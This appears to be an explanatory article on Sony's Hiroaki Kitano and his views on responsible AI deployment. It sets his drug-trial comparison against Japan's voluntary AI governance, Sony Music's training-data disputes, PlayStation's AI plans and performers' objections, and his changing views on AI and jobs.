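NEC, a Japanese technology company, goes further in involving outsiders. According to JEITA, a council of external experts advises NEC on its AI governance, but NEC itself decides whether to approve individual products.

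## Kitano on what a company owes when it deploys AI

In a short interview with BCG at Davos in January 2024, when he was Sony's CTO, Kitano gave his fullest account in English of what a company owes when it deploys AI. When asked about responsible AI, he raised three concerns: copyright, unequal benefits, and AI's risks, including its effects on jobs.

Kitano called copyright a critical issue. He said that generative AI needs an abundance of data, so it matters whether developers respect the rights in that data. It also matters whether a model's output comes too close to someone's artwork. This is a separate problem, because a developer could license every picture in its training set and still sell a model that copies one of them too closely. Kitano pointed to the lawsuits then under way but didn't say whether training should always require permission.

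Kitano's more unusual point was that generative AI benefits people unequally. Most software works the same way everywhere, but the quality of a generative model's answers depends on its training data. People who ask about a region the data barely covers get a "lousy answer", so access to a model doesn't guarantee that they benefit from it. Kitano wanted developers to be more transparent and to balance their training data more fairly.

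Kitano said very little about jobs. He grouped employment and "other risk issues" under responsible deployment, then turned to how companies should check a system before release.

### The comparison with drug trials

Kitano said that anyone who builds an AI system should check it against a specific ethical or legal standard and only then deploy it. He compared this to the pharmaceutical industry, where a new drug goes through several stages:

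- **Preclinical work:** Researchers test the drug in the laboratory and usually on animals.
- **Phase 1:** A small group of people takes it, mainly to find a safe dose.
- **Phase 2:** Patients take it, and researchers look for side effects and signs that it works.
- **Phase 3:** A much larger trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

In the United States, the company then sends its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse to approve the drug. Kitano was not sure AI would ever have such a regulator. He thought AI needed guidelines, and that a "decent company" should pay close attention to the quality and safety of what it builds and deploys.

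The comparison with drug trials works well in some respects. Drug companies pay for most of their own trials, so it isn't unusual for AI developers to test their own products. Developers can also start by testing a system on a few people and gradually expand the group before releasing it to millions. The comparison also supports Kitano's point about regions, since a trial in one population may not show how well a drug works in another.

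The comparison with drug development fails on who can refuse approval. An ethics committee must approve a drug trial before anyone takes the drug, and FDA reviewers examine the data afterwards. An AI company that follows voluntary guidelines, as Sony does, approves its own product, which few patients would find reassuring if drug companies did the same.

Kitano's comparison also ends when the company decides to "go for it", but rare failures often appear only after release. Suppose a system does something harmful once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 3,000 uses would have about a 74 percent chance of missing the problem (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). Sony's internal chat platform handles 130,000 requests a day, and at that volume the same failure would happen about 13 times a day. Drug regulators require companies to report side effects after approval for the same reason. Such reporting is even more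 necessary for AI, because models and their uses can change after release.

Such a trial doesn't cover two of Kitano's concerns, copyright infringement and job losses. If a developer infringes copyright by training a model, it does so before testing starts. Job losses appear only once many employers have adopted a system, so a pilot at one company can't measure them.

### Japan's preference for guidance

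Kitano has also advised the Japanese government on AI rules. In 2019 he was vice-chair of its council on principles for human-centric AI while leading a Keidanren task force on AI principles, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that he took part in the closed session in May 2023 that settled the government's provisional paper on AI policy.

On 26 December 2024, while still CTO, Kitano attended the meeting where two government panels approved the plan behind Japan's AI law, the decision most relevant to his Davos remarks. Nobody objected, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The summary omits speakers' names, so it is unclear what he argued for, but he was one of the members who accepted the plan.

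Under the plan, Japan would rely on existing laws and guidelines where it could and avoid rules that held back innovation. The government would write guidance based on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, and encourage companies to follow it. It would also investigate serious abuses and collect information from major developers. Medical devices and self-driving vehicles would stay under their own safety laws. Japan can therefore refuse to approve AI that counts as a medical device, somewhat as the FDA can, but it has no such power over an ordinary chatbot.

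Parliament passed the law in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. It sets no fines. At the December meeting, one member of the panels had already pointed out the weakness of voluntary rules. Under the OECD's AI principles, which Japan helped write, people harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it. The member doubted that Japanese employers using AI in recruitment were complying.

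Members of the expert panel that now advises the government, which also includes Kitano, have raised similar problems. At its first meeting, in September 2025, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka proposed discussing third-party certification, which would bring Japan closer to the drug model. At the second, in November, the law professor Naoto Ikegai said the government needed to monitor whether companies were following its guidance. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, said the institute was not as well staffed as its British counterpart.

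The government has since put more effort into speeding up the use of AI. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version of the country's new AI Basic Plan, including investment targets and institutional reform, by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office. The draft revision has a section on AI governance, but it also proposes a thorough review of laws and guidelines to help AI spread through society. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust".

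Some binding rules may still follow. The draft anticipates a change to the privacy law that would let companies share personal data without consent for some AI development and impose financial penalties on those that broke the conditions. JANE (2026), an association of internet businesses, complained that it was unclear which cases the penalties would cover. It also referred to a government guide from April 2026 on how civil liability applies to the use of AI. Liability partly addresses what Kitano's comparison leaves out, because a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to keep monitoring its product after release.

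### Whether a technology helps creators

Kitano told BCG that, in its own research, Sony decides whether to go ahead with a technology by asking if it benefits creators, makes people more creative and makes the world a better place.

An early version of this test changed Flow Machines, a Sony CSL system for composing music with AI. In an interview for the Innovative City Forum's *Thoughts on AI education strategy, the future of jobs* (2016), Kitano spoke enthusiastically about how it could extract John Coltrane's style from his music and write new songs in the style of the Beatles. By 2021 he had changed his mind about the value of this. He said in *Research for the Future of Humanity* that the Beatles-style music was popular on YouTube, but "this won't help the creators", who want original songs of their own.

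Sony CSL therefore changed the system to work with each composer's style. Composers enter their own phrases and instructions, and the software suggests what could come next. They can change a suggestion and feed it back in to get more options. Kitano said in SGInnovate's *Deep Tech Summit 2021 Spotlight* (2021) that the tool assists musicians and doesn't replace them.

Sony moved away from a popular demonstration, which is good evidence that the test can affect research. But the test doesn't specify which creators have to benefit. A composer who writes faster with Flow Machines benefits, while another who used to get some of that work may lose. The musicians whose recordings trained a system might get nothing. Kitano also described the test as a rule for R&D, so it need not apply when a Sony studio buys an AI tool from someone else.

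He gave a similar answer to people who feared that generative AI would destroy creativity: "trust human creativity". He may be right, but many artists worry instead about losing their income. An illustrator can be as creative as ever and still have no income because her clients have switched to an image generator.

### Sony Music's refusals, lawsuits and licences

Sony Music, Sony's record company, has taken a much harder line on training data than Kitano did at Davos. It sent more than 700 letters telling AI companies not to train on its content, according to We Rave You (2024). In 2023 it also had more than 20,000 AI-made songs taken down because they misused its artists' work. Sony Music, under its chairman Rob Stringer, made these decisions, not Kitano.

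In June 2024, Sony Music, Universal and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written descriptions, accusing them of copying recordings on a huge scale to train their models. By the end of November 2025, Universal had settled with Udio and Warner had settled with both services, while Sony Music was still suing both. But all three companies had licensed their music to Klay, a start-up that trains its model only on licensed recordings. Sony Music is therefore willing to allow AI training if the developer asks first and pays.

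This fits Kitano's concern about copyright, but whether it passes his creator test depends on the artists' share. A licence protects the owner of the rights, who isn't always the person who made the music. A record company often owns the recordings it releases and may be able to license them without asking each performer.

In September 2025, Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the Japanese creators' agency Cork and sits on the expert panel with Kitano, proposed paying creators more directly. He called for developers to disclose their training data and for a central body to handle permissions and payments, as JASRAC does for music in Japan. Such a body would help creators who can't afford to sue, though someone would still have to decide how much each work contributed to a model.

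Sony could also train models on works it already controls. This would avoid most disputes with outside owners, but it would not settle what performers should be paid. IEEE Spectrum discussed with Alice Xiang whether Sony could help create a different kind of generative AI.

### PlayStation's plans and the objections to them

PlayStation's managers, not Kitano, decide how its studios use AI, and he was no longer CTO when Sony set out its 2026 plans. In GamesRadar+'s *Sony says AI is "exciting," great for "synthetic assets"*, Sony also describes AI as an important foundation for its strategy. The Stack reported on new tools for Mockingbird, AI for hair, and fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular job.

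Mockingbird, which animates faces, had already featured in a dispute with performers. In March 2025 a leaked internal video showed an AI version of Aloy, the heroine of PlayStation's *Horizon* games, answering spoken questions in a synthetic voice. Ashly Burch, the actor who plays Aloy, said the studio had told her that the demonstration was not in active development and used none of her performances. She was still worried about the future of game acting and said performers needed consent, fair pay and transparency about how companies used AI.

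The studio's reply addressed Burch's voice and movements but not her wider concern. A company could use a voice that belongs to nobody and still hire fewer actors. The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA was on strike over AI at the time, and its targets included Sony-owned Insomniac Games. The agreement that ended the dispute in July 2025 requires employers to get consent before making a digital replica of a performer. It protects actors more than Kitano's test does, because actors can enforce it.

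Many developers also object to generative AI. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey, 52 percent of respondents said it was having a negative effect on the industry.

Totoki's promise that AI won't replace artists resembles Kitano's advice to trust human creativity. In August 2026, Totoki explained what PlayStation teams may and may not create with AI, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il CEO di Sony spiega cosa può essere creato con l'IA* (2026). Such limits are more useful to an animator than a general promise, provided that the studios write them down and apply them when a deadline is close.

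### Languages that models know poorly

Sony's conduct matches Kitano's Davos remarks best on regional data, where he was directly involved. In late 2024 Sony Research, which he then led, began working with AI Singapore, a national research programme that develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. Sony Research agreed to test the models and give feedback, with particular attention to Tamil, an official language of Singapore that tens of millions of people speak in southern India. Kitano said at the time that people in Southeast Asia speak more than 1,000 languages and that AI should meet the needs of all populations.

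This kind of testing can show where a model answers poorly in Tamil. To improve those answers, AI Singapore still needs enough good Tamil text, which again raises the question of permission and payment. A writer in a language with few published works has more bargaining power over each text but probably less money for a lawyer.

### His views since April 2025

As Chief Technology Fellow, Kitano has continued to speak about AI, mainly on the government's expert panel, of which he was still a member in June 2026. Officials summarised his remarks in the minutes, so the wording may not be exactly his.

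He now connects regional data with national security. At the November 2025 meeting, he discussed "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without depending on foreign suppliers. He said that AI that handles Japanese well would not be enough, because many Japanese companies operate worldwide, and that Japan should lead an international network of sovereign AI systems.

He also applied his argument about quality to AI after release. He said that young people talk to AI every day and may suffer psychologically if it suddenly refuses to respond, and that companies can't fully rely on AI that behaves unpredictably. He called for a system to assure quality, which goes somewhat further than the guidelines he wanted in 2024. The summary of his remarks gives no details of who would run this system or whether it could keep a product off the market.

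His views on work have changed the most. In 2016 he expected people to keep doing most jobs and did not foresee a drastic loss of work. He said the speed of change mattered because society could probably absorb the loss of 100 driving jobs much more easily over 20 years than over one. In September 2025 he told the panel that some Silicon Valley companies want to make labour optional. He said Japan needed to plan for such a future, perhaps one in which AI and robots earned about 30 percent of GDP by themselves. He also suggested raising the value of fields that AI can't easily enter, such as local traditional culture.

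The Cabinet Office presents the same change mainly as a solution to Japan's labor shortage. In July 2026 it cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2 percent on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Kitano's 2016 reasoning implies that the effect on those workers would depend heavily on how many years the change took.
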